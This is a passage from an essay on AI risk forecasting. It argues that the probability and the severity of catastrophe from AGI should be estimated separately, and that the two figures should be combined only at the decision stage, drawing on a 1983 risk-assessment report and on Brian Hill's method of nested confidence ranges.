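An organization can also give the two questions to different people. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a team whose only job is to estimate the danger at each stage of the project, while others decide what to do about it. She cites a 1983 US National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, which warned that mixing these jobs could distort people's view of a risk. Assessing a risk means describing it accurately, while managing it requires value judgments about which trade-offs are acceptable.

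The 1983 report stopped short of recommending separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the enormous stakes and pressure of international competition justify separate teams for AGI, and proposes measures such as weekly meetings to keep them in touch. This is a legitimate use of the stakes, because they justify measuring more carefully without influencing what the team should find.

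But her risk team would report probabilities of catastrophe, so it would need to report the difficulty separately. She also concedes that it may be impossible to separate technical and strategic decisions perfectly. Fear of falling behind a rival, for example, could make people accept more risk without noticing.

### When a decision needs one number

The main objection to separating the answers is that decisions need the combined figure. A government must either approve or refuse the release of an AI, so somebody has to consider the chance of disaster and its size together. If experts leave this to a busy minister, the minister may do it badly. Experts may also have good reason to lean towards the less harmful mistake, which Liefgreen and colleagues accept can be rational for forecasters who are unsure.

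The objection is right in an emergency. A cockpit alarm should tell the pilot to pull up without first giving separate estimates of the mountain's height and the chance of hitting it. But estimates of how many years of research alignment needs are seldom so urgent, and people who follow the procedure still combine their answers. They just do it once, at the end, where others can check the arithmetic.

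Combining the two questions too early also imposes one person's caution on everyone else. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of flooding. A school that closes whenever the chance is above 10% should close, and a factory that closes only above 40% should stay open. If the forecaster reports 45% because the flood would be severe, both will close. As Liefgreen and colleagues point out, exaggeration helps some people and harms others, and separate figures for probability and severity let each apply their own threshold.

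A single figure for risk can also hide what has changed. If a government hears only that the risk from AI has doubled, it can't tell whether a promising alignment method has failed or companies have put AI in charge of more power stations. The first might call for more research or a delay, and the second for limits on where companies use AI.

A formal decision can use separate judgments. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, a 2018 paper about climate reports, answers the complaint that nobody can do calculations with a statement of confidence. It represents an expert's beliefs as nested ranges, with more confidence in the wider ones, and points to the philosopher Brian Hill's method for making decisions with them.

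In Hill's approach, people need more confidence when more is at stake. Suppose an expert thinks that an alignment method has a 5–10% chance of failing, but would be highly confident only in a range of 1–30%. A company using the method on an AI system for a crossword app could plan for a chance of failure of up to 10%. A government deciding whether to let the same system run a power grid should plan for up to 30%. The expert gives both the same two ranges, and the stakes determine which one each uses.
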